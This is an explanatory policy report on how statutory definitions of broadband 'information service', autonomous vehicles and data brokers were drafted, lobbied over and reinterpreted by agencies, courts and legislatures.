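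In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed by 6–3. The justices disagreed about what it means to "offer" something. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared with Competing ISPs* (2005) explains that the majority saw transmission as a component of broadband, like the engine in a car, rather than a separate item, like a leash for a pet. By that reasoning, a car dealer sells cars but does not "offer" engines. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought broadband was more like pizza delivery, since a pizzeria that delivers does offer delivery, even if customers cannot buy it alone.

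The Court upheld the FCC's reading under *Chevron* because "offering" was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable, so it did not have to decide which comparison was better. The justices added that an agency could depart even from a court's earlier reading, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. Brand X therefore lost the case, but the cable companies could rely on the favorable definition only as long as the FCC agreed with them.

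The FCC soon gave telephone companies' broadband the same treatment, and mobile broadband followed in 2007. The subtitle of Rich's law review article *Brand X and the Wireline Broadband Report and Order* called the first two decisions "the beginning of the end" of the distinction between the categories, but the distinction soon mattered more, at least for broadband.

### Net neutrality and the three reversals

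Net neutrality rules forbid broadband companies from blocking websites or slowing some of them down. The FCC first tried to impose such rules while still classifying broadband as an information service. In 2008 it acted against Comcast for secretly degrading peer-to-peer file sharing, and in 2010 it adopted general rules. The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected both attempts. In the second case, decided in 2014, the court held that the FCC could impose such duties only on common carriers, so the FCC could not ban blocking unless it first classified broadband as a telecommunications service.

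| FCC decision | Category chosen for broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, under George W. Bush (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015, under Obama | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017, under Trump | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024, under Biden | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down in January 2025 |

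The D.C. Circuit thus approved opposite readings of the same sentence three years apart, and under *Chevron* it was right to do so if both were reasonable. The choice of reading mattered somewhat less in practice than it might appear, because in 2024 the FCC used forbearance, its power to waive statutory requirements, to drop most common-carrier duties for broadband, including rate regulation. The agency wanted the common-carrier classification mainly for the authority to make net neutrality rules.

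The FCC's reading has also been more stable than it may appear. The agency treated internet access as an information service, the reading the companies preferred, from 1998 to 2015, under presidents of both parties. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit calculated in 2024 that this reading had been in force for all but three of the act's 28 years.

Congress could have settled the question at any time. In 2019 the House passed a bill to restore the 2015 rules, but the Senate did not. Deference may have made such failures more likely, because a party that lost under one president could wait for the next one instead of compromising on a statute.

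### The end of deference

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 case that ended *Chevron* deference, began when herring fishing companies challenged a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for a government-approved observer on their boats. The Supreme Court held that a statute has a single best meaning and that any other reading is "not permissible." It also held that this meaning is fixed when the legislature enacts the statute and that courts must find it for themselves.

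Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, used broadband as an example of the problems with *Chevron*. He wrote that it let officials keep replacing one reasonable reading with another, and that sophisticated companies could lobby for the readings they wanted while ordinary people could not keep up. This is a fair criticism of deference in general, but in the broadband case sophisticated companies were the ones asking for deference to end.

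The industry won about six months later, when the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 order. Trade associations had challenged the order in several courts, and a judicial panel had assigned the case to the Sixth Circuit. Gibson Dunn's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC's "Net Neutrality" Order* (2025) credits the decision to arguments by CTIA, the wireless industry's association, and a broader industry coalition. The court rejected the companies' argument that *Brand X* barred the FCC's order because *Loper Bright* had left in place older decisions upholding specific agency actions. It held that *Brand X* protected only the 2002 cable ruling, so the judges had to interpret the definition themselves.

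The judges relied most on the phrase "offering of a capability". A broadband company neither makes nor stores the film on Netflix's servers, but it gives its customer the capability to retrieve it, and retrieving is one of the eight activities in the definition. The judges also found support elsewhere in the act, where section 230 treats a service that provides internet access as a kind of information service, and they gave weight to the FCC's early readings.

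The FCC reasonably objected that if connecting people to somebody else's information makes something an information service, then a telephone line is one too, because a caller retrieves information from a friend. The court answered that "information" here means something recorded, like data on a computer, whereas a telephone company transmits speech as the speaker produces it. This answer works for phone calls but is less convincing for lines that carry data. The judges accepted that DSL was properly a telecommunications service in 1998, though it too carried stored data to people's homes, because they reasoned that a DSL line by itself did not provide access to the internet.

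The FCC also argued that people's use of broadband had changed, and that by 2024 customers saw their provider mainly as a conduit to other companies' services. Under *Chevron*, that change could have justified a new reading. The Sixth Circuit found that it made no difference, because a provider that offers only a route to other companies' data still offers the capability to retrieve it.

### Whom the label has served since

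The companies that brought the case welcomed the "information service" label in a joint statement, predicting more investment, innovation and competition (NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC’s Title II Order*). The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025. In August, public interest groups called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" but decided not to take it to the Supreme Court (Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*). By then the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, had announced the deletion of 41 rules that were no longer in effect (Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Eliminates Already Defunct Net Neutrality Regulations*, 2025).

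Broadband companies also benefit from being described differently in copyright law. The 1998 safe harbor for transmission uses nearly the same definition that the 1996 Act gives for telecommunications. A company can therefore call itself a carrier when a record label sues it and an information service provider when the FCC wants to regulate it. These positions are consistent because an information service includes telecommunications.

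However, a broadband company that uses the label to escape a regulated category may also lose protection from state and local rules, as the hypothetical robot company Parcelbot might. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. State net neutrality laws stayed in force. In 2024 another appeals court had already let New York require low-priced broadband plans for poor households, partly because an agency with no power to regulate broadband rates cannot forbid a state to regulate them.

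Federal authority over broadband was still in dispute in 2026. When a broadband provider asked the FCC to override a Minneapolis suburb in a franchise dispute, the suburb answered that the FCC could not, because courts had held that broadband is not a telecommunications service (Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*). A cable industry group argued that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband rates (Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*). California accepted $1.8 billion in federal broadband money but told the federal government that it could keep enforcing its net neutrality law (Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*). National companies may come to prefer one federal regulator to fifty state regulators, though they would presumably prefer a federal ban on state rules even more.

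### What other agencies can do with an old definition

By the tests set out earlier, the prevailing reading of the 1996 definitions is industry-favored, because companies sought it over an alternative that was in force for three years and it narrows their duties. The text itself is not industry-favored, because regulators and a court had written most of it for other purposes. Courts also chose an industry-favored reading of section 230 in *Zeran*, but they did so almost at once, whereas an agency could keep changing the reading of the 1996 definitions until 2024.

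An agency that wants to apply an old definition to a new technology must now persuade a court that the words had that meaning when they were enacted. The agency's first reading also matters more than before, because under *Loper Bright* courts may give particular weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted around the time of enactment and kept. This gives companies a strong reason to influence an agency's earliest decisions, when few others are paying attention. It can also work against them, since an agency that began with a strict reading will find it harder to relax that reading later.

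The current reading is not necessarily permanent. The Supreme Court has not ruled on broadband since *Brand X*, so a future FCC could try again and hope for a different appeals court. Agencies also keep any discretion a statute gives them. In September 2025 the Second Circuit upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon under the confidentiality provisions of the Communications Act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation attributes the ruling to the court's finding that Congress had delegated some discretion to the FCC.

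The mobile half of the Sixth Circuit case illustrates that even an express power to update a definition may not be enough. A 1993 law makes a mobile service a common carrier if, among other things, it connects with "the public switched network", and it lets the FCC define that term by regulation. In 1993 the term meant the telephone network. The FCC expanded it in 2015, and again in 2024, to include networks that use internet addresses, which seems to be the kind of update such a power is for. The Sixth Circuit held that the FCC could not use the power to change what the words had originally meant. The judges emphasized the word "the", which pointed to one particular network. They suggested that the FCC would have had a better case if Congress had written "a public switched network".

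## Autonomous vehicle laws since Nevada's of 2011

State legislatures have found it easier than Congress or the FCC to change an early definition. Nevada passed the first American law on autonomous vehicles in 2011 and had replaced its definition twice by 2017. But the distinction between cars that drive themselves and cars that assist a human driver has lasted, and the manufacturer's description of a car can determine which category it falls into.

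### Nevada's three definitions

Google had quietly driven prototypes more than 100,000 miles in California, with a person behind the wheel, before any state had a law on autonomous vehicles. In January 2011 David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, met Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leaders, at a Las Vegas trade show. Goldwater suggested starting in Nevada, where the legislature prefers light regulation, and Google hired him. "And so in Nevada, we did our first bill," Levandowski later told students, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*. The bill, AB 511, passed too quickly for carmakers to influence it.

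AB 511 told Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules allowing autonomous vehicles on the state's highways. According to the digest in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, it defined an autonomous vehicle as one that "uses artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself". Stanford CIS (2011), a center for internet law, welcomed the bill but had reservations about this definition. Because the definition listed components, a car that navigated with cameras and stored maps might have fallen outside it. It also left unclear how much a car had to do by itself, at a time when some cars on sale could already park themselves.

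The Nevada DMV dealt with the second problem in its first regulation by reading the term to exclude parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and similar features, unless the car could also carry out all the mechanical operations of driving. Google helped with these rules too. The agency's head credited a Google lawyer with making them far shorter and less onerous, and at one drafting session Google answered the carmakers' suggestions while the DMV listened.

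In 2013 the Nevada Legislature moved the exclusion into the statute and replaced the list of components with a test of whether a car's technology could drive it without a person's active control or monitoring. In 2017 it replaced that test with a set of engineering levels, described below. The legislature normally meets every second year, so it made both changes within three regular sessions.

Google clearly influenced the first definition, but it is hard to show that the wording spared Google any duties. Google wanted legal permission to operate, and a broad definition gave that permission to more cars. The light rules favored Google more than the definition did.

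### California's exclusion and Uber's test cars

Google next asked California for a law. State Senator Alex Padilla sponsored the bill, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it at Google's headquarters in September 2012. Howard Posner, a legislative staffer, had argued that lawmakers should not yet authorize cars with no human aboard. Padilla declined to remove that authorization, and Posner inferred that Google was unwilling to give it up. Carmakers objected to being liable when Google's technology failed in one of their cars, but trial lawyers kept them liable. The act therefore favored Google more than it favored the car industry.

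In 2012, California defined autonomous technology much as Nevada would a year later, by its capability to drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". It excluded cars whose safety and assistance systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The exclusion made sense because it meant drivers would not need a special permit for cruise control. But with the word "monitoring" in it, a company could argue that any car with an attentive person in the driver's seat was only assisting that person.

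On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, and the California DMV ordered it to stop until it had a testing permit. *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (Reed, 2016) reports that Uber said its cars were not autonomous because they needed a person to watch them, and compared them to the driver assistance already on sale. Anthony Levandowski, the Uber executive who disputed the DMV's reading of the law (*Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, Fortune, 2016), had ridden with Padilla to the 2012 news conference announcing the California bill, before he joined Uber.

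Uber's reading had a fair basis in the statute's wording, but it would have exempted every test car with a driver from the permit requirement. The statute required a test driver to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the car, and under Uber's reading that monitoring made the car non-autonomous. In *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (Neri and Tigno 2016), the state Attorney General's office threatened to go to court and noted that 20 other companies had obtained permits. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Schneider 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber took the cars to Arizona, so no court ruled on the definition.

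The California DMV (2018) then used its updating power to delete the old wording from its testing rules and define an "autonomous test vehicle" as one that performs the whole driving task but requires a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. This answered Uber's argument, but the DMV kept an exclusion for driver-assistance systems that cannot drive for a sustained period without "constant control or active monitoring". A car that requires continuous supervision is hard to tell from one that cannot manage without active monitoring on the wording alone. The distinction depends on whether the supervision is a precaution during testing or a permanent part of the product, which the company knows best.

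The California Legislature also considered two changes that would have clarified the statute, but neither became law. The first, in 2017, would have excluded only cars that need a driver to remain "fully engaged in the driving task". The second, in a later session, would have added that the person monitoring the car must be in the driver's seat.

### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering association, first published its scale of driving automation in 2014, in a standard called J3016. The scale sorts systems by how they share the driving with a person.

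| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
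| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Nevada's 2017 definition covers cars designed to function at Level 3, 4 or 5. California added the same levels to its definition in 2024. The levels give legislators terms that engineers already use and other states share, so companies don't have to comply with fifty different definitions.

SAE's J3016 standard classifies a system by what its designers intend. This would have settled the Uber dispute in the DMV's favor, because a prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver watches it. It also means the manufacturer assigns the level, and the standard contains no road test that would prove the manufacturer wrong. SAE wrote the levels to describe products, and many of the engineers on its committees work for companies that sell those products.

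A state that adopts a private standard must also decide which edition applies. The California DMV's 2018 rules cited the September 2016 edition, and SAE revised the standard in 2018 and again in 2021. Citing one edition can leave the law out of date, but automatically adopting SAE's later editions lets a private association change who the law covers.

### Tesla and Level 2

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and navigates city streets while the driver watches. Tesla classes it as Level 2. Some owners use it for 95 percent of their trips, but the driver remains responsible (TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026)).

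In July 2025 Tesla began a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area called "Robotaxi". The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) describes it as a chauffeur service in which human drivers use the company's software. To carry passengers without drivers, Tesla would need further permits from the DMV and from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services. As of February 2026 Tesla held only the first DMV permit, for testing with a safety driver, and had not applied for more. CBT News reports that Tesla had logged 562 test miles in the state since 2016, none of them since 2019.

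The classification also spares Tesla from the quarterly reports on trips, mileage and incidents that companies with autonomous-vehicle permits give the CPUC. In 2025 Waymo, the Google project's successor, asked the CPUC to also require quarterly reports from ride services that use Level 2 cars. Tesla (2025) opposed this, quoting the 2012 act's exclusion. It argued that the reports would burden the CPUC with data of little value, exceed the agency's authority over autonomous vehicles, and discourage companies from using technology that saves lives. It added that federal regulators already collect reports of serious Level 2 crashes.

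Tesla's legal argument is reasonable, because a professional driver sits behind the wheel and is responsible for the car, unlike in an empty Waymo. The claim that the data would have little value is weaker. Tesla says that drivers using its software are seven times less likely to have an accident, and outsiders would need detailed data to check whether easier roads or newer cars explain the difference. Drafters can also require Level 2 crash reports without calling the cars autonomous, as the federal order does. A bill in the California Legislature (2025) would take the same approach and require that such reports go to the state DMV.

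Tesla's position is also harder to reconcile with its operations elsewhere. By November 2026, its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in some American cities, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). California's definition depends on what a car's technology can do, so if Tesla's cars in Texas can drive themselves with closely related software, a regulator could question whether its California cars are really incapable of it. Tesla could reply that the Texas service relies on mapped areas and remote staff that an ordinary customer's car lacks.

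California regulators have so far accepted the classification. In March 2026 a senior CPUC official confirmed to Electrek that Tesla's cars are "not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements". *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed CPUC decision from September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles but has no section on Level 2 cars. Under a draft from the California DMV (2026), having a person monitor from inside a car does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. The draft rules out Uber's argument more firmly but does little about Tesla's, because the technology must still be capable of driving without monitoring to qualify.

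Advertising law has affected Tesla more than the vehicle definition has. In its November 2025 filing, Tesla told the CPUC that the commission needed no new rules on how companies describe Level 2 cars, because the DMV already policed misleading advertising. A month later the DMV found that Tesla had broken the advertising law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV first gave the company 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot", and Tesla did so, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The general rule against misleading customers worked without anyone deciding whether the cars were autonomous.

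The exclusion now seems to favor Tesla, since it narrows Tesla's duties compared with Waymo's proposal. Tesla probably did not obtain it, because in 2012 it had not yet sold a car with Autopilot, and the established carmakers had more to gain from keeping their parking and cruise-control systems out of the law. Waymo, whose parent company did most to obtain the California act, now has the heavier duties. In November 2026 the DMV called Waymo's cars an imminent hazard and banned them from the state's freeways after they drove into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city it serves (Popa 2026, in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

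### Michigan's manufacturers

Michigan's legislature faced a dispute within the industry over who could run driverless taxis. A 2016 package of bills let companies operate "on-demand automated motor vehicle networks", meaning fleets that passengers summon by app. The early draft reserved these fleets for motor vehicle manufacturers, defined as companies already making and selling certified cars in the United States. That definition included General Motors and Ford but excluded Google and Uber, which bought cars from other companies and added their own technology.

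The technology companies objected, and legislators widened the text before Governor Rick Snyder signed it in December 2016. A company that had never sold a car to the public could qualify if it had driven automated vehicles at least a million miles on public roads with a test driver and carried $10 million of insurance. Alternatively, it could work with an established manufacturer. Google had driven about two million miles by then, and few if any of its rivals had reached one million. The amendment therefore opened the market to Google, but smaller startups would still have needed a carmaker as a partner.

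General Motors promoted bills similar to the carmakers' version in other states in 2017, with little success. If Michigan had kept the narrow definition, it would have reserved the market for companies that soon left it. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. Waymo announced plans for Detroit in 2025.

This is good evidence that companies fight over a definition when it decides who may enter a market, but weaker evidence of lock-in. The narrow wording failed within months because Google, a large and well-informed company, stood to lose by it. Pedestrians had less say, though the final act made manufacturers assume liability when a fleet car's driving system is at fault.

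### Who is driving when nobody is

Traffic laws assign duties to a driver, and states differ on who or what fills that role in an autonomous vehicle. In Michigan, it is the driving system. California's 2012 act names the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Texas chose the owner of the driving system in 2017. Federal regulators told Google in 2016 that they would treat the software as the "driver" where a vehicle safety standard mentions one.

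These choices affect who is held responsible when something goes wrong. Software cannot pay a fine, so Michigan's rule needs another clause to say who will. A rule that names the owner works well for Waymo, which runs its own fleet, but it could be unfair to somebody who buys a Cybercab, because the buyer cannot change how the car drives. The buyer might not even own the driving system, since carmakers usually license their software.

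California police could stop a driverless car for an illegal turn but had nobody to ticket. AB 1777, a 2024 law, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The law normally requires the manufacturer to pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV controls the company's permits, so repeated notices could harm the company more than a traffic fine would. Legislators delayed the new power until the DMV had written regulations for it.

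The DMV's wider rewrite of its rules in 2026 allowed self-driving trucks on California's roads. Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters, which represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa 2026, in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The lawsuit lets opponents challenge the rules without having to persuade the legislature, but it also makes any change by regulation less certain.

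### Local rules, Texas and Congress

Several states bar cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, as many did for ride-hailing companies. Nevada law (Nevada Legislature, 2024) makes the DMV the only body that can regulate the technology and forbids local governments to impose taxes, fees or other requirements on it. In California, the CPUC authorized expanded services by Waymo and Cruise in August 2023, although San Francisco officials complained that the cars obstructed fire engines. The Waymo approval has survived a legal challenge.

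A ban on local rules benefits a company even if the state later tightens its own, because the company still has only one regulator to persuade. Texas's 2017 law, for example, barred cities from regulating automated vehicles and required no special state permit to run them without a driver. In 2025 the legislature left the ban on city rules in place but required companies to get authorization from the state's DMV before operating driverless vehicles commercially, and let the agency suspend or revoke that authorization. Applicants largely certify for themselves that their vehicles can obey traffic law, and the Star still found far fewer barriers in Texas than in California in early 2026.

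Congress has tried since 2017 to replace some of these state laws. That year the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have displaced state rules on how automated vehicles are designed and perform, but the Senate did not pass it. Representative Bob Latta revived the name in 2026 for a bill that would require companies to assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough. The bill would also raise the number of vehicles a manufacturer can exempt from federal standards each year from 2,500 to 90,000, which matters for cars without steering wheels. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would let Level 4 and 5 trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard, regardless of state requirements.

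Other proposals concern how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep them from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how the cars drive, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

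Such requirements could disrupt the long-standing arrangement in which the federal government regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers. When software drives the car, a rule about how to pass a construction zone is arguably both a traffic rule and a vehicle performance standard. Federal law already overrides state performance standards that differ from a federal standard on the same subject. If courts treat driving as part of a car's performance, a federal rule on construction zones could limit what California may demand of Waymo, even if Congress passes none of these bills.

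## Data broker registration laws

The oldest American law on selling personal data, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, depends on intent, as SAE's levels depend on what a car's designers intend. It regulates "consumer reporting agencies", companies that regularly assemble information about people in order to supply "consumer reports". Information counts as a consumer report only if it is used, expected to be used or collected to judge whether a person should get credit, insurance, a job or something similar. The agencies must show people their own files, investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate.

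A company that sells the same facts for another purpose can stay outside the act. A list of people believed to be short of money is a consumer report if the seller expects landlords to use it to reject applicants, but probably not if the seller expects furniture stores to use it to decide who gets a catalog. Many sellers therefore forbid their customers to use the data for credit, hiring or housing. Such a disclaimer does not always protect the seller. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed its profiles to employers as a hiring tool. But most companies that traded in personal data had few duties under the 1970 act.

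### Vermont's definition, clause by clause

The Vermont Legislature's *H.764 (Act 171)* (2018) became law on May 22 without the governor's signature. It required data brokers to register with the state each year, pay $100 and keep their data secure. They also had to disclose whether people could opt out of their databases, but the act did not give anyone the right to opt out.

The Vermont Legislature's *2018 Vermont Statutes* (2018) defines a data broker as a business, or a unit of one, that "knowingly collects and sells or licenses to third parties" the personal information of a consumer with whom it "does not have a direct relationship". The definition excludes a company that compiles files on strangers purely for its own use, because the company must also sell or license the data. It also excludes a company whose data sales are "merely incidental to the business". The act sets no numerical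 threshold for "incidental", so a large company could argue that its data sales qualify even if they earn more than many brokers do.

The information can be as little as a name or an address, if the business has organized it to pass on to others. The list of data elements ends with anything else that would let a reasonable person identify the consumer "with reasonable certainty". That phrase leaves some doubt about whether records tied only to a phone's advertising number are covered, although someone who can see where a phone is at night can often work out whose it is.

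The law exempts four activities: running e-commerce or app platforms for others, providing directory assistance for telephone carriers, providing public information about people's work, and providing health or safety alerts. It does not exempt credit bureaus, and its definition of "business" expressly includes financial institutions.

The last condition matters most. The 2018 act never defines "direct relationship", but it gives examples, including past or present customers, users, employees, investors and donors. It sets no time limit and makes no distinction based on where the data came from. If an online shop sold someone a lamp in 2009, and later buys an estimate of that customer's income from another company and resells it, the sale does not make the shop a broker, because the data is about a past customer. A company that sold the same estimate without having a direct relationship with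 that person would have to register.

The condition excludes Google, Amazon and Meta with respect to their own users, who together include nearly every adult in Vermont. It also excludes a weather app that sells its users' locations.

### What the companies fought

The fullest account of the negotiations comes from Ryan Kriger, a former Vermont assistant attorney general who helped negotiate the act and drafted the report that led to it. Kriger testified to a House committee in February 2026, in a hearing transcribed by Golden Dome VT (2026). Lobbyists resisted the bill fiercely, and Kriger later heard that one major data broker had made killing it its main goal for the year. The resistance was puzzling at first, because the bill required little more of companies than disclosing that they existed, but one lobbyist explained that being called a data broker was like wearing a scarlet letter.

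The Association of National Advertisers also worked with the Data and Marketing Association and other industry groups against the bill, objecting that its definition of personal information was too broad and that it raised constitutional problems. The constitutional objection mattered in Vermont because in 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down one of the state's laws, which restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers while letting academics use them. Kriger said the drafters wanted an act that would survive a similar challenge, which is partly why it required so little.

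None of this shows that companies asked for the "direct relationship" condition. A committee draft from the Vermont Legislature (2018), dated January 11, already described data brokers as businesses that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Kriger defended the condition by saying that dropping it would have covered "almost everybody". The legislature did consider the wider option, at least as a question for later, when it asked the attorney general whether to regulate businesses that handle their own customers' data too, according to CCTV's *Vermont Attorney General Posts Privacy Protection Recommendations*.

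The companies won lighter duties. Kriger had wanted brokers to tell people when a breach exposed their files and to check who their buyers were, because some brokers had sold data directly to fraudsters. Under the compromise, brokers only had to tell the state whether they checked buyers and how many breaches they had suffered in the past year. The January draft also proposed legal standards for data about children, but the act only required a statement from any broker that knew it held such data.

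Kriger is not neutral about the act, but the account does not flatter it, and the draft supports Kriger's account on the main point. The large platforms benefited from the condition, but there is no sign that they sought it. The 2018 definition is therefore not clearly industry-favored by the test used for the other laws, although the duties attached to it were.

### California, Texas, Oregon and Congress

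California passed its own registration law in 2019, with a definition of "data broker" nearly identical to the core sentence of Vermont's. It left out Vermont's examples of a "direct relationship" and did not define the term. It took its definitions of "business" and "sell" from the state's general privacy act, which exempts many small companies but treats an exchange of data for something other than money as a sale. Kriger doubts that California would have acted without Vermont, because opponents of a bill can always object that nobody has done it before.

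California's law, unlike Vermont's, also exempted credit bureaus, financial institutions and insurers to the extent that existing credit, financial-privacy and insurance-privacy laws covered them. The Delete Act of 2023, which moved the registry to the state's privacy agency, added an exemption for health data.

The words "to the extent" make California's exemption partial. As Kriger explained to the Vermont committee, the credit bureaus have one arm that the 1970 act regulates and another that sells data outside it. Exempting the whole company would free the second arm and encourage other brokers to affiliate with a credit bureau. Exempting every type of data that the 1970 act covers would be worse, because the act covers anything that bears on a person's character. A partial exemption like California's avoids the first problem and reduces the second, but outsiders can't easily check which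 arm holds a given file.

Texas changed Vermont's definition more than Oregon did. Its 2023 law covers companies whose principal source of revenue is collecting, processing or transferring personal data that they did not collect directly from the people it describes. A company that trades in millions of records is therefore not covered if it earns most of its money elsewhere. Oregon's law, also from 2023, has a list of data elements similar to Vermont's and an exclusion for a company's own customers and users. Both states exempted activities already subject to the federal credit and financial-privacy laws.

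The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, also defines data brokers. It creates no registry, but it bars brokers from supplying sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. It defines a broker as a company that provides, for something of value, data about Americans that it "did not collect directly" from them. Like Texas, Congress based its definition on where the data came from, regardless of whether the person was a customer. This definition covers the lamp shop but leaves another gap. Many apps contain code that sends the user's location straight from the phone to an outside company. That company could argue that it collects the data directly, even though the user has never heard of it.

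### How California narrowed the exclusion

Because the California statute did not define "direct relationship", the privacy agency could define it in rules, which it adopted in November 2024 and revised the following year. Under the rules, a person has a direct relationship with a business only if they intentionally interacted with it to get, use or learn about its products. Contacting a company to exercise a privacy right or prove one's identity does not count. Merely collecting data directly from someone does not create a relationship either, so companies that collect data through code hidden in apps cannot claim one on that basis. A company that has a direct relationship with a customer is still a broker for any data it sells about that customer that it gathered outside their dealings with each other.

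Vermont's list of examples was in the statute, so changing it took another statute. The governor signed the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to data brokers and personal information* (2026) on June 16, 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, the act replaces the examples with wording very close to California's rule, but it does not change the core sentence of the 2018 definition.

| Company | Vermont, 2018 | Federal law, 2024 | California's rules, and Vermont from 2027 |
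|---|---|---|---|
| Resells purchased lists of strangers | Broker | Broker | Broker |
| Weather app selling its own users' locations | Not a broker | Not a broker | Probably not a broker |
| Maker of tracking code inside the weather app | Broker, if the data identify people | Arguably not a broker | Broker |
| Lamp shop reselling purchased data about past customers | Not a broker | Broker | Broker |

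The new wording matters for the large platforms because they track people on other companies' websites. Kriger gave the example of Facebook's pixels, small pieces of code on outside sites that report visits back to Facebook, and told the committee that the bill would bring such data within the definition. That may be optimistic, because the definition still requires a sale or a license, and a platform that uses the data to target advertisements without handing it over can say that it does neither. Kriger also proposed covering companies that collect more than 200 million records a year from their own users, to include Google, Amazon and Meta but not Home Depot. The legislature did not adopt this proposal.

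Vermont's 2026 act removed the four activity carve-outs and extended personal information to anything reasonably linkable to a device, which settles the doubt about whether advertising numbers are covered. Brokers must now check buyers' identities and notify people of breaches, as Kriger had wanted in 2018. Perhaps in return, corporate groups gained an exception for data passed between affiliates. Mondaq's *Vermont Just Changed the Rules for Data Brokers* notes that Texas has the same exception and that California is now the only one of these states without it. The exception applies to a "sale", but the definition of a broker also covers anyone who "licenses" data, so a company that charges its affiliate for access to a database might still be licensing it.

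The companies objected less to the definition this time. A committee member at the February hearing said that industry representatives supported updating the definitions but wanted to postpone a right to deletion until the state had a general privacy law. The final act roughly matched that position. Mondaq reported that brokers would have to honor deletion requests within 30 days, but the signed text requires a web page for such requests only "if the data broker permits deletion". The secretary of state is to study a single deletion system for all brokers and deliver a final report by December 2028.

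### How many brokers register

These definitions rely on companies to recognize that they are covered. In April 2025 two advocacy groups tested how well that works. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025), written with EFF, merged the registries of California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont, including California's older list from 2019 onward, and found 750 distinct companies or groups. It then checked each state's registry for all 750.

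| State | Companies registered elsewhere but not there | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 524 | 70% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| California | 291 | 39% |

Both groups say that the companies in these counts have not necessarily broken the law. Some of the 750 may have left the business since they registered, and a company that sells only Texans' data does not have to register in California. The states also define data brokers differently, and Texas's revenue test probably accounts for some of its gap, which is the largest. The data also contained small errors. EFF later noted that one company on the Vermont list, InfoPay, had registered there that January. However, the method cannot detect brokers that have never registered anywhere, and those brokers have the most to hide. California's registry grew by nearly 100 entries, to 522, in the weeks after the groups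 collected their data, which suggests that a fair number of the missing companies did belong on it.

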